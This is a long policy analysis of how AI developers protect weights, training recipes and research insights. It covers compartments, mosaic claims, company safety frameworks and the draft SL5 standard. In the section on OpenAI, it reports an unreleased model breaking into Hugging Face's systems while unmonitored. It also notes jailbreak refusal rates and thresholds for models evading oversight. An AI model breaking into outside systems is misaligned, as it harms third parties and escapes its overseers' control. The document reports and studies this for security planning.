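Now suppose the rival obtains three routine documents. A request for computing capacity includes the batch size, which is how much data the model processes between adjustments to its weights. A supplier's invoice shows what share of the training text is code. A bug report includes the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. The documents reveal three of the five settings, so only 4² = 16 recipes remain, and trying them all costs $16 million.

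Each document divides the cost of the search by four, but its value to a rival depends on what the rival already has. For a rival with $100 million to spend, one document is useless, because the remaining search would still cost $256 million. A second document brings the cost down to $64 million, which the rival can afford. To keep this rival out, the developer has to protect at least two of the three documents. Any two will do, so it can choose the ones that the fewest employees need.

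The example assumes that the settings are independent, so knowing one doesn't help the rival guess the others. Engineers often adjust the learning rate when they change the batch size, so a real rival that learned one could make a better guess at the other. The three documents might then leave fewer than 16 recipes.

It also assumes that the rival tries every combination of settings, which is necessary only if a partly correct recipe gives no useful clues. If the best value of each setting didn't depend on the others, the rival could run one baseline trial and then test the three alternatives for each unknown setting in turn.

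| Documents the rival has | Recipes left | Cost of trying them all | Cost of tuning one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | $1,024 million | $16 million |
| One | 256 | $256 million | $13 million |
| Two | 64 | $64 million | $10 million |
| Three | 16 | $16 million | $7 million |

In the last column, the three documents save the rival $9 million, compared with about $1 billion under exhaustive search. Real recipes probably fall in between, and a rival can reduce its costs further by running small trials first. A developer can estimate where its own recipe falls by changing two settings together and checking whether the result differs from what the separate changes would predict. If it does, scattered documents about those settings deserve more attention.

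### Where the pieces meet

Scattered facts used to be hard to find in a large company, which gave it some protection. An internal search engine makes them much easier to find, and chat archives often hold them alongside a colleague's explanation of why they matter. Experiment dashboards are worse, because they can list the settings of hundreds of runs next to the results, so someone who can see the whole dashboard doesn't have to infer anything. Senior staff can also collect the facts through their ordinary work. A head of research who attends every team's reviews, for example, may know all five settings without having opened a restricted file.

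AI assistants that can read everything bring these sources together. Suppose a company has 100,000 internal documents of 750 words each. A person who reads one every three minutes needs 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. RAND put the cost of GPT-4's output at half a cent per 750 words. If reading costs no more than that, a model could read the whole archive for at most $500.

Security staff at frontier companies increasingly worry that such tools will show people secrets they aren't cleared to see, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The company can reduce that risk by limiting the assistant to files the person asking can open.

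But this doesn't prevent aggregation. An engineer may be allowed to open the capacity request, the invoice and the bug report, but never think to compare them. If the assistant combines them in one answer, the usual rule of giving an answer the highest label among its sources would mark it as routine. A hacker who takes over the engineer's account also gets the assistant, and no longer needs to know the company's jargon or where it keeps things. The developer needs controls on the questions and answers as well as on the files. For example, it could flag answers that combine particular facts, or limit how many projects one query can search.

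A developer should measure how well an assistant can reconstruct a secret, because this depends on the model and on what the company's staff write down. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, described an earlier test of this kind, as Senior Circuit Judge Williams recalled in a court opinion. Called Operation Mosaic, it tested the mosaic theory and concerned harmless-looking information released to the public.

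A developer could run its own version of this test by giving an assistant the files open to an ordinary engineer, asking it for the training recipe and counting how many of the five settings it gets right. A second run without the three suspect documents would show whether the score depended on them. The assistant must not have been trained on the recipe, because it may then recall the settings instead of working them out from the files. The developer should repeat the test with each stronger model, because a thief can keep a stolen archive until a better model can work out the recipe from it. If the assistant fails this year, that is only weak evidence that the archive is safe to lose.

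### Dr Chen's request, level by level

The main remedy is to divide information into compartments and give each one a list of people allowed to see it. A general clearance is not enough to get in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this because a thief who breaks into one compartment gets only part of what the company knows, and because fewer employees know all of it.

The paper illustrates this with Dr Chen, the researcher who asked how a training recipe depends on its data and received the whole recipe in a chat channel. Chen works on the data team, which is deciding what data to prioritise. The paper follows the same request through all five insight security levels.

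Chen still gets everything at ISL1. The company encrypts and logs its messages and keeps its documents in central repositories, but any employee who can log in can read any of them. A thief who tricks one person out of a password can collect pieces from every team.

At ISL2, Chen has no access to the training team's repository. Chen asks a manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, and only good judgement stops them from sending the full recipe. Even so, someone who takes over Chen's account now gets only the data team's files and whatever other teams have shared with Chen.

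ISL3 turns this custom into a formal system. The training team's compartment gets a meaningless codeword, ALPINE, and the data team's becomes SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join. When an ALPINE researcher writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, the monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. This monitoring is the first control in the scenario that can detect aggregation, because a spy's requests to many compartments form a pattern even if each request might look reasonable alone.

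At ISL4, two ALPINE staff must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker with full control of every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. The summary carries a hidden mark unique to its recipient. If the summary turns up at a competitor, the company can trace it to a particular transfer and date. Taint tracking also covers any document that Chen bases on the summary.

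At ISL5 the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. The request goes through administrators who may know it exists but may not see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place. An adversary that wants both teams' secrets has to mount a separate operation against each.

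The scenario slightly overstates how well SUMMIT and ALPINE are separated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that at ISL5 a hacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems learns nothing about ALPINE. But those systems hold the summary, which was written to tell Chen something about ALPINE's recipe. One summary may be harmless, but after two years of honest requests SUMMIT could hold 30 of them, and together they might reveal some of the settings. The researcher who prepares a new summary should therefore check it against both the recipe and everything ALPINE has already released to that team.

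### What compartments cost research

Researchers make progress by combining ideas, which is also what the thief wants to do. Suppose a company has ten promising techniques, which form 45 possible pairs. If the company splits the techniques into two compartments of five, 25 of those pairs are divided between the compartments, so no ordinary researcher can study them. That is more than half the total. Most pairs are probably worthless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones are. A mediated request like Chen's works only for someone who already knows what to ask.

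The administrative work is easier to estimate. If 40 researchers each make two requests a month and each summary takes two hours to write, the company spends 1,920 hours a year on summaries, about one researcher's full-time work. The delays may be a bigger problem, because a two-hour job that waits four days for approval can hold up an experiment on expensive chips.

As a compromise, a developer can let a few senior researchers into several compartments to look for useful combinations. This recovers many of the lost pairs, but it also makes those researchers the best targets in the company. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out such shared access for the most sensitive compartments, and staff who move between them may face a cooling-off period. At ISL3 and ISL4, a developer could reasonably accept the risk for a handful of people whom it screens and monitors closely.

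The better way to reduce the burden is to put the boundaries where few people need to cross them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to each company. A company might, for example, separate new architectures from methods of processing training data, existing capabilities from future research directions, or general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities. They suggest placing boundaries where access needs differ, and drawing them tighter around techniques that transfer easily to other systems or will stay valuable for a long time.

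Of these examples, the boundary around dangerous capabilities looks the easiest to justify, since someone working to cut training costs rarely needs to know how a colleague got weapons knowledge out of a model. The boundary between architecture and data is much harder to maintain. Chen's question, a normal one for a data researcher, crossed a similar boundary.

In the 1,024-recipe example, a developer could split the five settings among three compartments so that none held more than two. A thief who broke into one compartment would still have at least 64 possible recipes to try. But the few people who launch the training run need all five settings, so the developer would have to guard them, and the system that launches the run, as carefully as the complete recipe.

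### Testing a mosaic claim

Aggregation is a real risk, but it is also an easy excuse for overprotecting assets. Almost any document could be a piece of some secret, so a cautious security team could use that argument to put all of the company's assets in the top tier.

David Pozen raised this problem in 2005, as a Yale law student, in a study of how US agencies used the mosaic theory to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests. In the abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he called the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways that invited abuse. If an agency asserts that an unknown adversary might combine a fact with other unknown facts, nobody can prove it wrong. Pozen told WNYC Studios that this makes the argument attractive to agencies that know their case for secrecy is weak.

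Pozen's worst example was North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft. After the attacks of September 2001, the government closed a class of deportation hearings to the press and public, arguing that scattered details might help terrorists. The court accepted this for all the hearings at once, without considering what any particular hearing might reveal. Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which a court had rejected a mosaic claim. In that case, a reporter named Gerstein asked for summary statistics on searches that the FBI carried out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt to the pattern, but the court examined the argument for itself and ordered the release.

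Other critics have drawn similar distinctions. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observed that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world but that people usually offer it as an argument. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, objected that the government used the theory both to restrict what the public could learn and to expand what the government itself could collect.

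The best reply to Pozen, raised by the interviewer, is that the agencies that analyse intelligence are the most likely to know which facts an adversary could combine. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to plausible claims but thought they should still review them. The same arrangement would suit a company. Its researchers know best how someone could reconstruct a recipe, but they should have to explain how before they restrict other people's documents.

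A developer can require anyone who makes a mosaic claim to name the secret, the pieces and the inference that connects them. For the training recipe, the entry might read:

- Secret: the five settings of the current training recipe.
- Pieces: batch sizes in capacity requests, the share of code on supplier invoices, and learning rates in bug reports.
- Inference: the three together reduce the possible recipes from 1,024 to 16.

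Someone can now check the claim. If the batch size is already public, restricting the capacity requests achieves nothing. The inference may also work only in hindsight, because people who know a recipe tend to see hints of it everywhere. To test this, a researcher from another team, or an AI assistant that has never seen the recipe, should try to reconstruct it from the listed pieces. If they fail, the claim is weaker, though a skilled rival might still succeed.

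When the claim holds up, the developer should restrict as little as possible. It can often remove a number from a document instead of restricting the whole document. Obama asked classifiers, where practicable, to move a small amount of classified material into a separate addendum so that the rest could circulate. An engineer could file a bug report without the learning rate and put the rate in an attached restricted note. The list of pieces would show a thief what to collect, so it should be in the same tier as the secret. Ordinary staff need only the resulting rule, such as "leave learning rates out of bug reports."

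US government practice supports writing these decisions down. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires officials to record their decisions about compilations in a classification guide. If someone challenges a decision, they must be ready to describe in writing the specific damage that disclosure would cause. They must also review each guide at least every five years, but that is far too slow for a training recipe that may be obsolete within a year.

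Obama also told agencies not to classify information when there was significant doubt about the need, and to protect employees from retribution for challenging a classification. A developer could adopt both rules for commercial secrets. But if the combined pieces might help someone make a weapon, the developer has good reason to reverse the first rule and restrict them until the doubt is resolved.

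The check also helps with safety evidence. A developer might withhold harmless-looking figures from a public risk report because together they would reveal its methods. It can't explain the inference publicly without revealing the secret, but it can show all three parts of the entry to a vetted reviewer, who can then say publicly whether the claim was sound.

This check will miss any combination of pieces that nobody in the company has thought of, including one that depends on a piece the rival already holds. Deleting old chat archives, limiting bulk downloads and restricting how much of the company's data one search can cover would all make even unforeseen combinations harder to put together.

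## Where company frameworks draw the lines

Most leading AI developers publish a framework that describes how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they do when they find any. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published theirs by December 2025.

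Most company frameworks require stronger safeguards, including security for the weights, when a model crosses or approaches a capability threshold. This makes them the best public record of how developers rank their models. They are a poor guide to how developers rank their other assets, partly because the companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes, not to protect trade secrets.

### Google's levels for weights

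Google has the most explicit tiers. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, recommends a minimum security level for each of five thresholds. It borrows RAND's numbering and adds its own level, 2+, between SL2 and SL3.

| What the model can do | Level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, adding severe harm | 2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be OC3 thieves |
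| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage |
| Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add severe harm (an exploratory threshold) | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, but the speed-up will come from models combined with workflows |
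| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

Level 2+ adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The insider measures fill a gap in SL2. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and security staff who look for intruders around the clock. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the new level but criticizes the framework for still depending on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability.

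Google commits to less than its level numbers suggest, because it adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the measures RAND listed for reaching them. This is a reasonable choice, since RAND itself warned against treating those measures as a compliance standard, but it means that nobody outside Google can check a claim of "level 3" against a list. Google also says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. That could work for level 2+, but level 4 may involve isolating the weights and hardening whole data centres, and a company that waits until then to plan this work will probably be too late.

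Google's reason for putting weapons help at 2+ holds only if the thief is also the eventual user. A criminal group with no interest in biology could steal the weights to sell them, or publish them out of spite, and then anybody could use them. Level 2+ should stop some such groups, since Google designed it with well-resourced criminals in mind, but the stated reason doesn't justify choosing 2+ over a higher level.

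The reason for the cyber threshold is better, but it works best for thefts that become public, because defenders can't adapt to a theft they don't know about, and a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. Automated defence still helps if the defenders have a model as good as the stolen one. They usually will if Google has already released the model, but if it is still inside the company, the thief may have months in which nobody else can match it.

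Google also has two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks it considers significant but not severe. One concerns weapons and the other concerns models that might evade human oversight. Neither has a security level, so Google judges whether the protection a model already has is adequate.

Google runs its full capability assessment before a model's first external release. It also monitors capabilities throughout development, and sets alert thresholds slightly below the real ones to get some warning. Still, a developer copying this scheme should assess what a thief could do with a new model before using it widely inside the company.

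### When the workflow does the accelerating

Google chose level 3 instead of level 4 for a model that speeds up AI research because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A workflow here would include the tools, code, data and routines that let models run experiments and pass on the results. Since the weights are only part of the system, Google concludes that stealing them does less damage and that very costly security for them is harder to justify.

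The premise is plausible, but Google assigns no protection level to the workflows. It defines its security measures as protection against the theft or unauthorised alteration of weights. If the weights hold less of the value, as Google argues, the rest must be somewhere else, where the framework doesn't protect it.

Suppose a model and its workflow together let a company do two years of research in one. If a thief with only the weights could build an equally good workflow in a month, the weights would hold nearly all the value, and the argument for a lower level would fail. If that took the thief two years, the argument would succeed, but the workflow would be one of the company's most valuable assets. It would also be much easier to steal, because it is mostly code and documents.

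Google could reply that each part makes the other harder to exploit because a thief needs both, but this holds only if the company deliberately keeps the model and the workflow apart. If a thief has a 30 per cent chance of stealing each one and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting both is 9 per cent. But researchers use the two together, often on the same network, and if one break-in yields both, the chance is back to 30 per cent.

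Nobody has published good evidence on how hard such a workflow is to rebuild. Barbaste and colleagues examined a 100-line coding agent that performed well, which suggests that a thief could replace some of the workflow quickly. But the agent's task was fixing bugs, a much smaller job than running a research programme. Until there is better evidence, a developer should give the workflow at least the same protection level as the weights it was built around.

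The trigger for level 3 is also late, because a model crosses this threshold only once Google "has" used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up as a result. By then the model has been in use for some time, perhaps at a lower level of protection. For comparison, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026. If Google found the same speed-up in its own work and AI was the cause, it could hardly deny that progress had accelerated substantially, although the framework doesn't give a figure.

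The cost condition for level 4 could exclude a dangerous model. A model that could replace a research team but cost three times as much to run would fall short of the threshold as Google words it, even though a government in a hurry might gladly pay that much.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and its replacement

Anthropic's early policies worked much like Google's but made a stronger promise. They grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

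Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, though it had not established that it was. The main trigger was the model's possible ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The security half of the standard covered model weights. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect that month, Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excluded three groups:

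- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee
- roughly ten other groups that have the resources of a state and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about
- sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can ask for it

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard about a week before activating it. ASL-3 therefore does not correspond to RAND's Security Level 3, which does cover insiders.

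Anthropic's general reason for leaving out the strongest attackers was that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is fairly convincing for states, because a government with a weapons programme already employs experts who are better than a 2025 chatbot. It is unconvincing for insiders, because an employee who steals the weights can give them to someone the model would help a great deal. Google's reason for level 2+ has the same flaw.

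Version 2.2 also described a future ASL-4 security standard that would protect model weights against theft by states. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have needed at least that standard.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For higher capability levels, Anthropic recommends security close to RAND's SL4, a higher standard than ASL-3. This is a goal for all developers to achieve together, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach that level before training a more capable model.

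Anthropic now sets out its own plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. When it announced the new policy, it described these plans as public goals on which it would grade itself, not as hard commitments. One goal was to start research projects on ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to reach very high levels of information security. Another was to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

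The goal about records is more relevant to protecting assets other than weights, because someone who slowly collects research secrets from many teams leaves traces in such records even without touching a weight file. The records would also be very valuable to a thief, so they would need at least the tier of the most sensitive work they describe.

A company can meet a goal of starting research projects without making its weights any safer, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's risk reports to learn what has changed. METR's doubts about the monitoring behind the August 2026 report concerned misaligned models rather than theft, but they are a reason not to assume that the unpublished details of weight security are better than the published ones.

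The new structure is more honest than a promise the company might have broken, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding where to store a checkpoint. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold had to meet a particular standard. The new policy contains an ambition for the industry and a list of goals for the company, so the engineer has to ask someone which applies.

### OpenAI's list of assets, and the test that Astra gave it

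OpenAI wrote one of its two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets that OpenAI's security programme must protect. This list is wider than Google's, but OpenAI doesn't rank the three assets or give any of them a level.

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model offers roughly what an attacker could find in public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking on a larger scale. With the right tools, a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI lists measures for protecting unreleased weights in general, including encryption,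 detailed logging and approval by more than one person, but does not say that the weights of a tier 3 model need better protection than those of a tier 2 model.

The framework also gives little detail about which attackers these measures should stop. The company screens and trains its staff and looks for unusual activity by insiders, but it doesn't name any class of outside attacker. Its certifications under general information security standards show that it manages security systematically, but not whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

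OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release, comes closer to a system of tiers. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs security controls that meet the standard set for that level. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards and security would be sufficient for a model at Critical, and the framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had.

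OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI tightened access to networks and tools, improved the encryption and protection of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released it two days later.

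OpenAI raised protection on suspicion, without waiting for proof, and accepted delays, which is a point in favour of tiers triggered by capability. But the case also shows how little time a company has if it defines its top tier only when a model gets there. In three weeks, a company can encrypt checkpoints and remove people from access lists, but it can't vet staff or build an isolated data centre. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption and stricter access controls for the checkpoints. RAND lists encryption from SL1 onwards, so an outsider can't tell from this which attackers the new protection would stop.

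In September OpenAI described two ways a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions by itself. Theft of the weights was not prominent in this account, though it is one way for malicious people to use the model. Most of the evidence was about safeguards that a thief could remove. For example, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

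Google and OpenAI would also classify the same model quite differently. OpenAI treats a model like Astra as needing more protection than anything it had built before. Google's framework has only one cyber threshold, for which it recommends level 2+, so a model that can attack well-defended systems by itself gets the same recommended level as one that barely meets the threshold.

In another incident, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A security tier based on expected capability would be too low for a model underestimated in this way, which is another reason to start new models in the top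 tier.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The company now requires monitoring that, according to Constantin, adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI did not appear to have published the new framework by early December, so the 2025 version is still the one to check a model against.

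### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The frameworks of the other large American developers fall between Google's numbered levels and OpenAI's unranked list. METR compared the 2025 versions, which differ most in how clearly they name the attacker.

Microsoft's framework draws the clearest lines. All of the company's frontier models get baseline security. A model with a high risk rating needs protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and one with a critical rating needs the strongest protection available. Microsoft admits that the industry doesn't yet have adequate methods for the critical tier, and it expects them to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast weights can leave a network.

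Meta's tiers depend on whether a model would uniquely enable one of several catastrophic scenarios. Meta restricts a high-risk model to a core research team. If the risk is critical, it stops development, limits access to a small number of experts and protects the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The commercial condition is odd in a tier meant for catastrophic risk, because it lets the cost to Meta limit how well it protects everyone else. Meta has since revised its framework, so these rules may be out of date.

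Amazon's security measures protect a model's guardrails as well as its weights, since someone who tampered with the guardrails could access the model's dangerous abilities without stealing anything. The measures take effect in a single step, when a model crosses a critical threshold.

xAI aims to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. This aim clearly excludes theft by states. The phrase "critical model information" is broad enough to include an unpublished architecture or training method, so xAI may have committed to protecting more than weights. But the phrase doesn't define a tier that an employee could apply to a particular document.

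### How much one company's security is worth

Several developers argue that strong security does the public little good unless everyone adopts it. Google goes furthest, saying its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". It repeats the point for level 4, where security would cost the most. Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, which reflects a similar view.

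A simple calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company's weights are stolen is about 67 per cent.

| Who cuts its own risk from 20 to 2 per cent | Chance that at least one model gets out |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% |
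| One company | 60% |
| Four companies | 26% |
| All five | 10% |

If one company alone pays for excellent security, the public's risk falls by only seven percentage points. The true reduction may be even smaller, because a thief who can't get into one company will try another. The industry also includes companies that haven't made promises. METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks includes neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek.

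But the calculation assumes that the models are equally dangerous. If one company has a model that nobody else can match, the other four have nothing comparable to steal, so its security cuts the public's risk from 20 to 2 per cent while its lead lasts. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all been in this position at times, and a company is most likely to be in it when it has just trained a new model. The calculation also assumes that one theft is as bad as five. If each additional thief adds to the danger, preventing one theft is worthwhile even when another company loses its weights. So it is true that security is "less effective alone", but too strong to say that it is "effective only if everyone does it". A company also keeps the full commercial benefit of protecting its model, whatever its competitors do.

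The stronger claim matters because it supports exceptions. Google may accept a lower security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than other publicly available models with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google needs such an exception because it measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. As open-weight models improve, a new model could cross a threshold while adding almost nothing to what people can already download.

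"Publicly available" can also describe a model that people use through a website while its weights stay secret. If another company guards those weights badly but nobody has stolen them, nobody has yet gained the dangerous abilities through its weak security. The exception therefore makes sense only for weights that are already public or known to have leaked.

Google has another, broader exception. It can accept a model's existing security if this matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities. If two companies had equally dangerous models at level 2+ when both should be at level 3, each could cite the other's security to justify staying there. Nothing suggests that Google has used the exception this way. But a developer writing its own rules should compare its models with what a thief can already get, and disregard competitors' lax security.

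OpenAI handles the same problem more cautiously. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. First it has to confirm that the risk has changed, publicly admit that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The public admission is the most valuable condition because it makes it difficult for OpenAI to quietly lower its requirements in response to a competitor.

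### What the frameworks leave without a tier

None of these companies publishes graded security levels for anything except its models. The table shows how little they commit to for other assets.

| Asset | Google, v3.1 | Anthropic, ASL-3 standard | OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Level 2+, 3 or 4, depending on capability | Protection against most attackers except states and sophisticated insiders | Named as critical; controls but no levels | Meta and Microsoft add protection as risk rises; Amazon has one step; xAI aims to stop non-state thieves |
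| Algorithmic insights and source code | No level | No level | Not named as critical | No level, though xAI's "critical model information" may include some |
| Training data | May be checked for tampering; no level for secrecy | No level | Named as critical; no levels | No level |
| User data | No level | No level | Named as critical; no levels | No level |
| Evaluation results and plans | No level | No level | Not named as critical | No level |

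Companies may protect assets that their public frameworks leave out. They have trade secrets worth billions of dollars and security teams to protect them, and Google notes that other considerations may lead it to protect a model more strictly than the framework requires. The companies very probably have internal classification schemes that cover code, data and plans, but they have made no public commitment on the omitted assets that anyone could hold them to.

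The companies haven't explained these omissions, but some likely reasons are sound. The frameworks address catastrophic harm, and losing a customer list or a cheaper way to serve models would not be catastrophic. This justifies leaving out most plans and product code, but not the transcripts of a successful weapons test or an inexpensive technique for extracting weapons knowledge from an open-weight model.

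The companies also had no common scale to use until July 2026, when RAND published its levels for algorithmic insights. Google and OpenAI had already published their current documents by then, and Anthropic's took effect that same month.

Commitments to protect knowledge are also harder to keep than commitments to protect weights, because a company can count the copies of a weight file but not the people who remember a training trick. Its lawyers will be reluctant to let it promise a level of secrecy that one conversation could break, especially now that some laws make published frameworks binding.

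Of the reasons a developer might give for not publishing protection levels for its insights, outsiders should trust the need for secrecy least. A detailed list of a company's most valuable insights would help a thief, as would a list of the attackers it can't stop. But Google publishes levels for weights without revealing where the weights are or how it guards them. A developer could do the same for insights by stating that its most important unpublished techniques meet a level such as ISL3, without naming any of them.

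## What outside standards and laws require

One draft standard lists research secrets among the assets to protect. Laws in Europe and the United States concentrate on model weights, much as developers' own frameworks do.

### Two physical tiers in the draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5, RAND's top security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft standard therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse the result. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

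The draft's critical assets include research, software, models' inputs and outputs, and "covered models". Covered models are frontier models that have passed a capability threshold and that the developer has designated for SL5 protection.

Thiergart and colleagues give weights and research different physical protection. Everything sensitive sits on a network with no outside connection. That network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that train, run, fine-tune or study the internals of covered models. The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write or edit code inside them. Elsewhere on the isolated network, people and AI agents can try out code that has not passed full human review.

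The division exists because research depends on running half-finished code, which could leak the weights if it ran on a machine that holds them. It complicates large training runs, because each enclave has to fit in one building and two enclaves may not connect directly. A company that wanted to train one model at two sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them every day, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem.

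Research secrets mostly end up in the outer tier, where protection is still far stronger than at any ordinary company. But the draft's main safeguard against theft from the enclaves is a cap on outgoing data, which doesn't protect secrets because they are so small. A cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day would stretch the theft of a two-terabyte model over a year, while the 10 most valuable kilobytes of research would get out in about a sixth of a second. The building rules could also leave research less protected. Developers apply a subset of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and the subset depends on whether they are worried only about weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen algorithms. A developer could choose the narrower set even though the draft lists research as a critical asset.

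The draft lets the developer choose which models are covered and doesn't explain why. The choice is defensible, because only the developer can test a model that nobody else has seen, and any threshold written into a standard would soon be out of date. But each designation costs the developer money and slows its research, so it has a reason to designate few models or to do it late. Outsiders might not check the rest of the work either, because the company's own security chief certifies the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

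A developer can reduce the problem by setting its thresholds before it has a model near them. The draft offers some guidance on this, since its main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research. Google recommends only level 4 for a model at a similar threshold, one level below the draft. At the higher level, the developer also tries to stop the operations that matter most to the most capable states.

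### Levels for people and levels for assets

The draft also sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access each job gives to covered models and critical infrastructure. It summarises a scheme that the task force published in full in November 2025 as *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring |
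| SenL-3 | The same form | More intensive | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Accept two-person approval; give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (people with custody of weights) | As for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of their work on compartmented systems | Follow special rules for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

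The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The levels differ much more in their interviews and duties. Some of the duties may be hard to enforce. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how far a company can monitor staff in California and Illinois, or how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service without government help.

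The scheme also has a practical problem. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and every terminal on the isolated network is in a secure area. Taken literally, these rules mean that a researcher who never touches the weights needs either SenL-5 clearance, like the custodians, or a custodian to escort them all day. If 300 researchers use the network, clearing them all would mean the top level is no longer limited to a few people.

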